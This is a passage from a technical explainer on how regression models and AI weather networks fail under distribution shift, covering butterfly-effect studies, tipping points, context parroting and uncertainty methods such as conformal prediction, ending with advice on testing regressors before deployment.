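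Researchers who study predictability often use "butterfly effect" to mean this finite limit rather than chaos in general. In physics-based simulations, tiny differences first grow in areas of rain and thunderstorms, where they can change the whole cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread to larger scales and affect the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this behaviour in Pangu-Weather, one of the networks from the previous section, and compared it with ICON, a German physics-based model. Each model made five forecasts from slightly different versions of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021. Selz and Craig measured the forecasts' spread by adding the variances of the east–west and north–south winds.

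Pangu-Weather and ICON behaved similarly when the starting differences matched the uncertainty in today's measurements. The spread in Pangu-Weather shrank during the first day, then grew at a rate of 2.2 per day, compared with 1.7 for ICON. After three days, Pangu-Weather's spread was about half of ICON's.

The researchers then made the starting differences a thousand times smaller. In ICON the spread grew extremely fast in the first few hours, but in Pangu-Weather it only tripled over three days. By then its variance was about 100,000 times too small, so the wind differences, which scale with the square root of variance, were about 300 times too small. Yet Pangu-Weather's three-day wind forecasts were slightly more accurate than ICON's.

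If spread always grew at 2.2 per day, each thousandfold reduction in the starting error would extend the forecast by about six days. Someone who used Pangu-Weather to decide whether better satellites were worth the money would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of very precise measurements.

The follow-up *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested six models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. Some models showed no fast error growth. Others did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it depended on whether the model ran on a GPU or a CPU. Since models of very different size and design all failed, Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause. Both studies used the same single starting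 date, though the forecasts covered the whole globe and many kinds of weather.

### Coarse data and better forecasts

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the role of the training data. The networks were trained on simulations of Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates the atmosphere with 8 slow variables for the large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. All the networks had the same architecture and squared-error loss, but some received only the slow variables and others received all of them. The time step in the training data was 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the step used to solve the equations.

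The networks forecast the slow variables well when they used only those variables and the longest step, but tiny errors then grew at the same slow rate regardless of size. When the networks used all the variables and the shortest step, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the equations, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that a network without the fast variables learns their average effect on the slow ones. Because it doesn't track each fast variable, it avoids the errors that would spread from them. The Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables in this network was about an eighth of the true one, so by the horizon formula the same starting error takes about eight times as long to grow. The forecast is only useful for that long if the average effect is a good enough substitute for the real one, which it seems to have been here.

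Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each one continuously, whereas forecasters normally use the 24-hour network as often as possible and the others only to fill the gaps. As the step got shorter, tiny errors grew faster and more like they do in ICON, but the period of useful forecast skill fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour step to 2.0 days with the 1-hour step.

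Rollout error may explain part of this loss of skill. A two-day forecast takes 48 steps with the hourly network but only two with the daily one, so the hourly network's own errors can accumulate over many more steps. In the Lorenz 96 experiments, networks with only the slow variables showed mostly slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so taking more steps doesn't by itself produce the butterfly effect, though it could still make forecasts less accurate.

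The fast growth in the hourly version of Pangu-Weather may also not be physical. In physics-based models the growth is strongest where it rains, but in Pangu-Weather it isn't always. At the smallest scales, the spread also becomes larger than it should be given the variation in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth only "butterfly-like".

Their results weaken the idea that the effect is missing because networks predict averages. All the Lorenz 96 networks minimised squared error, yet fast growth appeared when the data were complete. GenCast also lacks the effect, even though it doesn't average over possible outcomes in the way those networks do.

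A network trained on ERA5 to predict the past had useful skill 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting the past should be almost impossible for the real atmosphere. Friction and mixing remove small differences as time moves forward, so in reverse any small error in those differences grows explosively. The network's skill supports the view that these networks learn a smoother, more predictable system than the real one.

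### Forecasts that generate their own spread

Newer networks produce an ensemble by adding random numbers inside the model, which might make their spread more realistic. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these networks (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It used 50 forecasts from each model and the same starting date as Selz and Craig.

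At scales of 4,000 kilometres and more, the spread grew realistically in all four networks. At about 400 kilometres, the spreads of the ECMWF ensemble and three of the networks were already at their maximum at the start. Only NeuralGCM started with a much smaller spread, less than a tenth of ECMWF's, and that spread did not grow as expected. Chen and colleagues conclude that the networks have difficulty reproducing the fast growth of small errors, but at this scale only NeuralGCM's initial spread was small enough to test this. A stronger test would start the other three networks with tiny differences too.

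They also found that energy passes from small scales to large ones in the ECMWF ensemble. The three purely data-driven networks did not reproduce this transfer, even though they had realistic amounts of energy at each scale. NeuralGCM did reproduce it, but had too little energy at the scales between a thunderstorm and a large weather system. A realistic amount of energy at every scale is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned how the atmosphere produces it.

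### Whether the missing growth is a fault

The missing error growth hardly matters for tomorrow's forecast. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would start to dominate only if errors in the starting state fell to about 10% of their present size. Until then, most error growth comes from larger errors, which the networks handle fairly well. In some weather situations, however, the butterfly effect may already limit forecasts.

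There is also precedent for leaving physics out, since many physics-based models use equations without sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and have little influence on the weather. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that small, fast processes matter far more to the weather than sound waves do. They consider the missing growth an advantage for forecasting large-scale weather days ahead, but a defect in a model meant to represent the physics. They are most concerned about networks that simulate the climate over many years, because developers usually train these on even coarser data.

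Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The physics of AI weather models* that networks may solve different physical equations from those in conventional models. They found that networks with different architectures represent the atmosphere in similar ways. This is consistent with the networks solving a common, simplified system, but similar networks trained on similar data could also share the same mistakes.

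The missing growth is therefore a fault if the user needs to know how predictable the atmosphere is, or how much a very small disturbance matters. If the user only needs the most accurate forecast for next week, correcting it could make the model worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the same loss of detail might also contribute to the networks' difficulties with unprecedented storms, but they did not test this.

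### Regimes that the data never reached

So far the system has stayed on the same attractor as in the training data. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches and then stays in. It can be a single resting point, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set like the values of the logistic map. Its basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

A system can have several attractors. In the equation

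dx/dt = x − x³

the state moves towards 1 if it starts above zero and towards −1 if it starts below. Someone who only records runs that start above zero will never see a negative value, however long the recordings are. The following equation fits all those recordings equally well:

dx/dt = x − x³ + 3·relu(−x)²

The extra term is zero for positive x, but below zero it makes the state settle at about −0.30 instead of −1. This is the same problem as for a single prediction outside the support, except that the courier firm will eventually get a longer trip. A system without outside disturbances never leaves its basin, so observing it for longer doesn't help.

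Göring and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a model can represent any smooth system, infinitely many versions of it match the data perfectly in the observed basins and are wrong elsewhere. They also trained three kinds of model on data from one basin of the Duffing system, an oscillator with two resting points. Across 50 training runs of each kind, the models generally failed in the other basin. They did better when trained on data from both basins, but not when given more data from the first.

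In another experiment, the researchers took 20 networks that already reproduced both basins and trained them further on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. Ordinary training can therefore make a network lose a correct solution for the unseen basin. The researchers found that the correct solutions weren't stable under training, which could move the networks away from them without increasing the loss on the training basin.

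The result changes if the developers know the form of the equations. SINDy, a method that builds an equation from a list of candidate terms, can recover x − x³ from positive values alone if the list contains the right terms and no others that could produce the same values there. Göring and colleagues prove that a single run is usually enough for such a method. One exception is a run that satisfies a simple equation. If an orbit is a perfect circle with x² + y² = 1, for example, the method can add any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to its equations without changing the fit. The method also fails if the list lacks a necessary term. For the Duffing system, leaving out the cubic term made the result wrong outside the observed region.

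### Forecasting past a tipping point

At a tipping point, a small change in outside conditions makes the system switch to different long-run behaviour. Adding a constant p to the equation above gives dx/dt = x − x³ + p. If a system starts at rest near −1 and p slowly rises from zero, the resting point rises to about −0.6. When p passes 0.385, the lower resting point disappears and the state moves to about 1.15. A network that learned from the slow rise and continued the trend would miss the jump.

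Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, report that networks can predict behaviour beyond a tipping point without any data from the new regime. They train one network on many versions of a system that differ in a control parameter such as p. The versions share most of the network's weights, but each has its own small set of numbers, called features, that adjusts those weights. These features tend to follow the control parameter, so the researchers predict a new regime by fitting a formula to the learned features and extending it to new parameter values.

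Earlier models of this kind usually failed outside the training range, and Trede and colleagues identify three causes:

- **Too many effects.** In many physical equations the parameter affects only one or two terms, but in the network a feature can change every weight. Small errors in these unnecessary effects grow as the feature moves outside its training range. The remedy is a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.
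- **One feature for two jobs.** The same feature controls both where the system rests and how quickly nearby states approach or separate. In real systems these can change at different rates, so the researchers use a separate feature for each.
- **Time steps.** A parameter that enters the continuous equations in a straight line has a curved effect over a finite time step. A network whose weights change in a straight line can't reproduce this, and the resulting error grows with the square of both the parameter and the time step.

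Penalties and separate features don't solve the third problem, but Trede and colleagues derive a formula for how far a user can extrapolate before the leading part of the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The formula assumes that the network has learned the linear part of the effect correctly. Networks that directly learn the continuous equations avoid the problem.

In one test, the training data came from the Lorenz-63 equations, a simple model of convection, at parameter values where the system settles at one of two resting points. The network with the penalty reproduced the chaos that begins when the parameter passes about 24.74, while the network without it failed at the transition. In another test, the data came from a chemical oscillator at rest. Networks with separate features predicted that it would start to oscillate and later come to rest again.

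These results are consistent with the proof by Göring and colleagues because the method adds assumptions. The parameter must enter the equations linearly, or in another single form that the user can convert to a linear one, and it should affect only a few terms. The formula for the features must also remain correct outside the training range. These conditions are reasonable for many textbook equations, including the two tested. For a climate or an ecosystem, researchers may not know whether the conditions hold, and the data would also be noisy and lack some variables.

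### Copying the past

Some recent networks, called time-series foundation models, are pretrained on a huge and varied collection of data and are meant to forecast systems that were not in that collection. Given a stretch of recent values, called the context, the model continues the series without further training. If it forecasts an unfamiliar chaotic system well, it may seem to have inferred the rule behind the data.

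*Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) shows that a much simpler method does better. It finds the earlier stretch of the context most similar to the last few values and copies whatever came next. If it reaches the end of the context, it repeats the copied part. Zhang and Gilpin developed the method after noticing that Chronos, one of the foundation models, often forecast chaotic systems this way.

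The comparison covered 135 simulated chaotic systems with three to six variables each, using 20 random starting points per system. Each method forecast the next 10 Lyapunov times from a context of 512 values, which spanned about 17 Lyapunov times. Parroting had lower forecast errors than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and even DynaMix, which was designed specifically for dynamical systems. Parroting also reproduced the long-run distribution of states better than any of them, and needed about a million times less computation than Chronos.

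Forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often approached the average quickly and lost the oscillations. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training with squared error, an explanation that fits the logistic map example. Chronos instead learns to assign probabilities to a set of possible values, which encourages varied forecasts.

The results were closer on four other kinds of data. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps for parroting and for the best foundation model on each kind.

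| Data | Parroting | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | Moirai: 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | Moirai: 0.684 |
| Coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | Chronos: 0.111 |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | Moirai: 0.004 |

The horizon formula helps to explain when copying works. The best match in the past is never exact, and the gap between it and the present acts as a starting error. With a context of length L, Zhang and Gilpin show that the typical gap shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the attractor, a measure of how many independent directions its states fill. Putting this gap into the formula gives a horizon that grows as

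ln(L) / (λ·d)

To extend the forecast by one Lyapunov time, the user therefore has to make the context e^d times longer. That factor is about 7 for an attractor of dimension 2 and about 22,000 for one of dimension 10, so copying is impractical for the global atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from similar past cases would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Weather networks work with about 40 years, so they can't be relying on copies of whole past states.

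Forecasts made by parroting eventually repeat, so they aren't chaotic, but over a limited stretch they can have the right Lyapunov exponent and mix of frequencies. A foundation model could therefore do well on these measures without learning anything about the system. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that copying can't pass, such as predicting behaviour at a parameter value that doesn't appear in the context.

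However, foundation models may be able to do more than copy. With short contexts, Chronos was more accurate than parroting, perhaps because it continues local trends. Parroting also relies on the system's behaviour staying the same over time, so it would do badly on a series with a steady upward trend, whereas newer foundation models can handle such a series.

There is little evidence so far that newer models have overcome the problem. In 2025, *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* tested several foundation models on the Lorenz system without further training. Panda, a model pretrained on chaotic systems, averaged −59.6, where higher scores are better. Chronos scored −7.3 and the tabular network TabPFN scored 28.8. Training on chaotic data was therefore not enough to make Panda reliable even on one of the best-known chaotic systems.

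*Noise Titration* (2026) reports that FERN, a model trained for the task, had errors one to two orders of magnitude lower than foundation models on chaotic systems. Many of the foundation models' forecasts drifted until they were uninformative, and the models did even worse when the system's parameters changed over time, as one would expect if they were copying. The gap was much smaller on systems that weren't chaotic. But a trained model has an advantage over one given only a short context, so this comparison is better evidence of the value of training than of how well the best possible foundation model would do.

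*ChaosNexus* (2025) presents another foundation model for chaotic systems and compares it with Panda, Chronos and a version of Chronos trained further on chaotic data. The last comparison helps separate the benefit of the architecture from that of the data. Showing that such a model has learned to do more than copy would also require comparing it with parroting on the same contexts, including some in which the system changes.

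## Whether uncertainty estimates warn of failure

These failures would do less harm if the regressor gave a warning when it was likely to be wrong. A network trained with squared error gives none, because its only output is an estimate of the conditional mean. If it predicts 35 minutes, the courier firm can't tell whether such trips always take about 35 minutes, whether they take either 20 minutes or 65, or whether the training data included no trips like this one. Developers therefore add an estimate of uncertainty, often an interval that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. An interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it.

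### Noise and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in outcomes when the inputs are the same, for example because a level crossing is sometimes closed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which may have had too little training data or may have the wrong form. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) explains that only epistemic uncertainty can be reduced.

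Only epistemic uncertainty should rise merely because an input is unfamiliar. If the records contain no 300-kilometre trips, they leave the average duration of such a trip undetermined. But the lack of these trips doesn't show whether their durations vary more or less than those of trips in town.

A user cares about the total error, wherever it comes from. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, call a regressor unreliable at an input x when

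P(|Y − g(x)| > ε | x) > γ

where ε is the largest acceptable error and γ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose durations follow a normal distribution and the firm can accept an error of 15 minutes. If the standard deviation is 5 minutes and the network predicts the correct mean, the chance of a larger error is 0.3%. If the prediction is 10 minutes off, the chance is 16%. But if the prediction is correct and the standard deviation is 15 minutes, the chance is 32%, even if this is the most common trip in the records. A detector of large errors should therefore sometimes disagree with a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

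### Predicted variance, ensembles and distance

The simplest way to estimate noise is to have the network output a standard deviation σ(x) as well as a mean μ(x). Training minimises the average of

ln σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ(x)²

The second term penalises a small σ where errors are large, and the first keeps σ from growing everywhere. If the errors are normal, μ ± 1.645σ covers 90% of outcomes. But σ(x) is also a regression output, so outside the support of the training data, the data constrain it no better than they constrain the mean. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) note in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* that this method captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty.

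An ensemble adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Developers train M networks from different random starting weights and combine their outputs:

μ̂ = (1/M) Σ μᵢ

σ̂² = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̂)²

The first part of σ̂² is the average predicted noise, and the second is the networks' disagreement. Suppose three networks each predict a noise of 5 minutes. For a 20-kilometre trip their means are 40, 41 and 42 minutes, so σ̂ is 5.1. For the 300-kilometre trip their means are 300, 390 and 450, so σ̂ is 62. The ensemble gives a clear warning, but its 90% interval runs from 278 to 482 minutes and still misses a true duration of 200. (Weather centres' ensemble forecasts work differently, and "Forecasting record-breaking weather" covers their calibration on records.)

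Other methods measure how much an input's features differ from those of the training data. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the 512 features that their networks computed for each training image. A new image with a low density under this mixture counts as unfamiliar. Another version uses the average distance to the ten nearest training images in feature space. In both, the system gives no prediction if the score is more extreme than for 95% of validation images, so it also rejects about 5% of ordinary inputs. If the network did not need some aspect of the input to fit its training data, the features may not record it, and a change in that aspect may not affect the score.

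### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals from the errors that a finished network makes on fresh data. The split version has four steps:

1. Train the network on part of the data and keep n other records for calibration.
2. Compute the absolute error |y − g(x)| on each calibration record.
3. Sort these errors and let q be the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, for 90% coverage.
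4. For a new input x, give the interval g(x) ± q.

With 99 calibration records, q is the 90th smallest error. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration records and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof holds for any network, however inaccurate, and any distribution of errors.

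This basic version gives every input an interval of the same width, so it can't warn about a particular case. A variant called conformalised quantile regression trains a model to output a lower and an upper limit for each input, then moves both limits by a constant chosen on the calibration records.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose the courier's intervals cover 94% of town deliveries, which are 95% of the total, but only 14% of rural ones. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 90%, the guaranteed level. If rural deliveries grow to half of the total, coverage falls to 54%, even though the calibration records included both kinds of delivery.

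### How a bias defeats a calibrated interval

A shift often adds a systematic error to the predictions. Suppose the network was right on average and its interval of ±1.645σ covered 90% of outcomes. After the shift, the outcomes average 2σ more than the network predicts. With Z for a standard normal variable, the coverage is

P(−1.645 ≤ 2 + Z ≤ 1.645) = Φ(−0.355) − Φ(−3.645) ≈ 0.36

For the courier, with σ at 5 minutes, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 8.2 minutes. If roadworks add 10 minutes to every trip, only 36% of deliveries fall inside it. A 5-minute delay (1σ) would have left 74% inside. To cover 90% again after the 10-minute delay, the interval would have to be twice as wide, at ±16.4 minutes (3.28σ). But the firm would need to know about the delay to choose that width, and it could then add 10 minutes to each prediction instead. Conformal intervals fail in the same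 way, because q is calculated from errors made before the roadworks.

Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) report a fall of this size on real data in *SteelAgent*. They examined conformalised intervals for the tensile strength of steel, using gradient-boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. On a random split, the 90% intervals covered 91.0% of outcomes and had a mean width of 378 megapascals. Coverage was 83.1% on grades of steel that were not in the training data and 37.6% on data from unseen sources. The mean width for unseen sources was 412 megapascals, only 9% more than on the random split, so the intervals would have given an engineer almost no sign that coverage had fallen.

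### Reweighting the calibration records

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to restore the guarantee when only the mixture of inputs has changed. Let w(x) be the density of inputs at x after the shift divided by the density before it. Each calibration error gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where the sum runs over the calibration records and x is the new input. The new case has a weight too, w(x) divided by the same total, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. Then q is the smallest value for which the errors up to q hold 90% of the weight.

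Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration records are rural, and the rural share of trips then rises from 5% to 50%. A rural record has w = 0.50/0.05 = 10 and a town record has w = 0.50/0.95 = 0.53, so each group holds half of the calibration weight. The result now depends heavily on 50 records. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 190 instead of 1,000. With only 40 calibration records, two of them rural, a new rural trip would hold 20% of the weight. The calibration errors would hold the other 80%, which is less than the 90% required, so the method would return an infinite interval, in effect giving no answer.

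Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using linear regression. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test outcomes. When the researchers resampled the test set to make some inputs more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. Reweighting with the true ratio raised it to 90.8%. In practice nobody knows the ratio, so they also estimated it with a classifier that learned to tell new inputs from calibration inputs, and coverage was 91.0%.

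Where the density before the shift is zero, w(x) is undefined because it divides by that density. The proof rules this out by assuming that any set of inputs with zero probability before the shift also has zero probability after it. No weighting of calibration errors from trips of up to 40 kilometres can show how large the errors will be on trips of 300 kilometres.

Software that caps the weights can hide this limit. One of the classifiers in the wing test was sometimes certain that an input came from the new set, which implies an infinite weight. The researchers therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. That was harmless in their test, where the true ratio was finite everywhere. For a 300-kilometre trip, the same cap could produce a finite interval that the theory doesn't support. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that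 reweighting also requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same.

### Coverage on shifted data

Gustafsson and colleagues ran an early broad test of ten such methods on regressors, using twelve image datasets. They adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation outcomes, then measured coverage on the test images. The first test in the table, counting cells in artificial microscope images, has no shift. In the second, the training images contain 51 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. In the heart test, networks estimate the volume of a chamber from ultrasound images. The training images show the heart at the end of a contraction, and the test images show it just before one, when the chamber is larger. In the last three tests, networks estimate the area of skin lesions, cell nuclei or buildings in images from new places.

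| Test | Conformal | Predicted variance | Ensemble with predicted variance | Predicted variance with density filter | Share the filter accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Cell counts, wider range | 55% | 54% | 59% | 89% | 54% |
| Heart volume | 60% | 73% | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| Skin lesions | 71% | 80% | 82% | 82% | 85% |
| Cell nuclei | 84% | 59% | 55% | 60% | 91% |
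| Buildings | 64% | 70% | 81% | 77% | 65% |

No method was reliable when the data shifted, although all were well calibrated without a shift. Of the three unfiltered methods, the ensemble had the best coverage on most of the shifted tests but the worst on cell nuclei, where the plain conformal intervals did much better. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this exception.

The density filter worked almost perfectly on the artificial cell images and poorly on the real images. Calculations from the averages show that, for the cell counts, the unfiltered intervals would have covered only about 14% of the rejected images, so about 86% of the rejections prevented a failure. For heart volume, they would have covered about 68% of the rejected images, compared with 75% of the accepted ones. The filter flagged many heart images as unusual, but this was hardly related to whether the interval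 was wrong.

Lawal and colleagues tested the 95% intervals of twelve methods on seven engineering datasets, under a milder and a harder shift. Under the milder shift, the new inputs still overlapped the training inputs. The harder shift took the inputs outside the training range in five datasets, for example to concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two, the harder shift was a change in conditions, to a new kind of fault for an aircraft engine and from autumn to winter for an air-quality sensor.

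On ordinary test data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under the harder shift, the eleven methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75% coverage, and no method was consistently best. The intervals of tree-based models stopped changing beyond the training range. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made the intervals too narrow, as in the example of the three networks. Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the data, reached full coverage in some cases, but with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes.

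The twelfth method was reweighted conformal prediction. Its coverage stayed near 95% on the inputs where it gave an interval, but under the harder shift it abstained 85% of the time, and 98% of the time on the five datasets that went outside the training range. On the few concrete samples where it gave an interval, its coverage was only 67%. It abstained just as often with exact weights. The researchers regard abstaining as legitimate when the calibration data contain no information about the new inputs, and this seems right. But a developer who saw only the coverage figure would think the method had solved the problem.

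Tuning doesn't easily solve the problem either. Lawal and colleagues found that improvements on ordinary validation data carried over to ordinary test data and to the milder shift, but had almost no relation to results under the harder shift (a rank correlation of 0.04).

### Sorting inputs by risk

*PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Anirudh and colleagues, 2023) combines disagreement between predictions with a second score, because disagreement alone is an incomplete guide to error. Its network receives a training example r, called the anchor, and the difference x − r between the input x and the anchor. Changing the anchor gives several predictions for the same input, and their spread is the uncertainty.

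The second score, non-conformity, reverses the roles by making the new input the anchor. The network then predicts the outcome of a training example, which the developers already know. For the 300-kilometre trip, the network would predict the duration of a recorded 20-kilometre trip, described as 280 kilometres shorter than the new one. If it predicts −30 minutes and the recorded trip took 40, the error is 70 minutes. The score is the largest such error over a set of training examples, and calculating it doesn't require the outcome of the new trip.

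PAGER then divides each score into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and sorts the inputs into four groups:

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues report that PAGER detects failures more accurately than earlier methods that use only uncertainty or only the inputs. They count a false negative when an input in one of the two safer groups has an error among the largest fifth in its batch, and a false positive when an input in one of the two riskier groups has an error among the smallest fifth. These measures, like the groups, are relative to the batch, so PAGER will still place some inputs in the safer groups even if every prediction is badly wrong. A chemist can use it to decide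 which candidate molecules to check first, but not to judge whether any of the predictions are good enough to use.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead presents VIDS, a method that lets new inputs change the model's uncertainty about its weights. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a distribution over possible weights, and training narrows it to the weights that fit the data. Suppose every van in the courier's records carried the same load. The data then can't separate the effect of the load from the constant in the model, so many combinations of the two fit equally well. Those combinations give different predictions for a van with a different load. In an ordinary Bayesian model the prediction for that van may also become less certain, but by an amount that depends on a prior fixed in advance, whereas VIDS makes the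 prior depend on the new input.

New inputs are rarely available during training, so VIDS imitates shifts by drawing many small random samples from the training data. Some samples will by chance have an unusual mixture of inputs, which makes this a natural way to prepare a network for a change in proportions. It is less clear how it prepares the network for inputs outside the support of the training data, because the samples contain none.

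In an artificial test where the noise grew with x, researchers trained four methods on x values from 0 to 0.5 and tested them on values up to 1. Only VIDS reproduced the growth in noise. On three real regression datasets, its RMSE was the lowest or close to it. But those tests used linear models and measured prediction accuracy, so they don't show whether VIDS's intervals keep their coverage on real shifted data.

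### Hard cases for a detector

A model can predict correctly on some unfamiliar inputs. For example, a ReLU network that has learned a linear relation can be right far outside its training range, yet any measure of distance from the training data will flag those inputs. Volkov and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's error is exactly 1 everywhere, so an interval of ±1 contains every true value however far the inputs are from the training data.

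Slavutsky and Blei use a classifier with one input to explain why distance from the training data isn't enough to predict whether a model will fail. Failure depends on whether the region missing from the data contains something the model needed to learn. If the training data lie close to the boundary between the two classes, the classifier will do well even on distant inputs, because it has learned where the boundary is. A classifier trained only on data at the two extremes will do badly in the middle, where the boundary is.

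The opposite case, a wrong prediction with low uncertainty, is more dangerous. Thiagarajan and colleagues show an example in which a network's predictions outside the support were clearly wrong but had low uncertainty. Shortcuts can have the same effect. In a structural failure, all the members of an ensemble rely on the courier's fee about equally, so after the price cut they agree on a wrong prediction. If they relied on it to different degrees, they would disagree, which would give some warning.

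None of the scores described here can detect concept shift, because they use only the inputs, as the first section showed. When roadworks slow every trip, for example, the ratio w(x) is 1 everywhere, so even reweighted conformal prediction leaves the intervals unchanged.

Only outcomes can reveal such a change. Volkov and colleagues suggest tracking the coverage of recent intervals and investigating when it falls below a limit such as 85%. If the true coverage is still 90%, coverage over a window of 50 deliveries will fall below 85% by chance about 12% of the time, but over a window of 500 the probability is less than one in a thousand. The courier collects 500 outcomes quickly, but an engineer predicting how strong concrete will be after 50 years can't wait for them. Low coverage also doesn't show what kind of shift has occurred. The section "Testing regressors before deployment" discusses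 how to estimate accuracy without outcomes.

### What an alarm is worth without a fallback

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a prediction interval that misses the true value costs L, and using a fallback, such as measuring the quantity by hand, costs C. The fallback is worth using when the chance of a miss exceeds C/L.

In Gustafsson and colleagues' heart test, the interval missed the true value for 25% of the accepted images and would have missed it for about 32% of the rejected ones. Whether or not there is an alarm, a hospital should measure all of these hearts by hand if a manual measurement costs a fifth as much as a miss, and none of them if it costs half as much. The alarm changes the decision only when the ratio of these two costs (C/L) is between 0.25 and 0.32. For the cell counts, the miss rates are 11% and 86%, so the alarm is useful over a much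 wider range of cost ratios.

Gustafsson and colleagues expect that users in medicine and other safety-critical fields would accept a system that often declines to answer, provided that the prediction intervals it does give are calibrated. This is reasonable if a doctor can take over. But Lawal and colleagues give the example of a power plant that has to schedule its output for a heatwave hotter than any in its records. If the model declines to predict, the operators still have to decide how much power to schedule.

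If a detector flags a heatwave day as unfamiliar, grid operators might hold more power in reserve. How much they need depends on how large the forecast error could be, and a detector that only flags unfamiliar days doesn't estimate that. An older model is no safer as a fallback if its developers trained it on the same records, because those records contain no such heatwave.

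## Testing regressors before deployment

A random sample of the old records can't show how a regressor will cope with unfamiliar data, so developers have to build other tests. They also need to plan these tests in advance, because the choice of shifts can make the same model look robust or fragile. A sensible order is:

1. State the operating domain, the range of conditions in which people will use the system.
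2. List the shifts that could occur there.
3. Build a test for each shift.
4. Choose baselines and scores.
5. Fix the pass marks before seeing any results.
6. Run the model in parallel with the existing system before relying on it.

### From operating domain to pass marks

The courier firm might state its operating domain as trips of up to 60 kilometres within the county, at any hour, when there is no snow on the roads. A dispatcher makes the estimate for any other trip. The software must be able to check each condition before it makes a prediction, so "no unusual traffic" would be a poor condition. Ranges alone may not be enough. If the records contain long trips and night trips but no long trips at night, the firm should either exclude that combination or test it.

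A narrower domain makes a system easier to test but less useful. Lohn gives the example of limiting self-driving cars to sunny, dry regions, where they encounter dangerous conditions less often.

The list of shifts has to come mostly from people who know the business, since a price cut planned for next spring won't appear in the old records. The courier's list might include rural contracts, new prices, broken satellite receivers and roadworks. It will never be complete, so a model that passes every test may still fail on a shift nobody thought of.

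Baselines show whether an error is large for the conditions. Suppose the network's average error rises from 5 minutes to 8 in heavy rain, while the error of the dispatchers' rule of thumb rises from 7 to 15. The network has become less accurate, but replacing it with the rule would increase the error further. The firm should make this comparison separately for each kind of trip.

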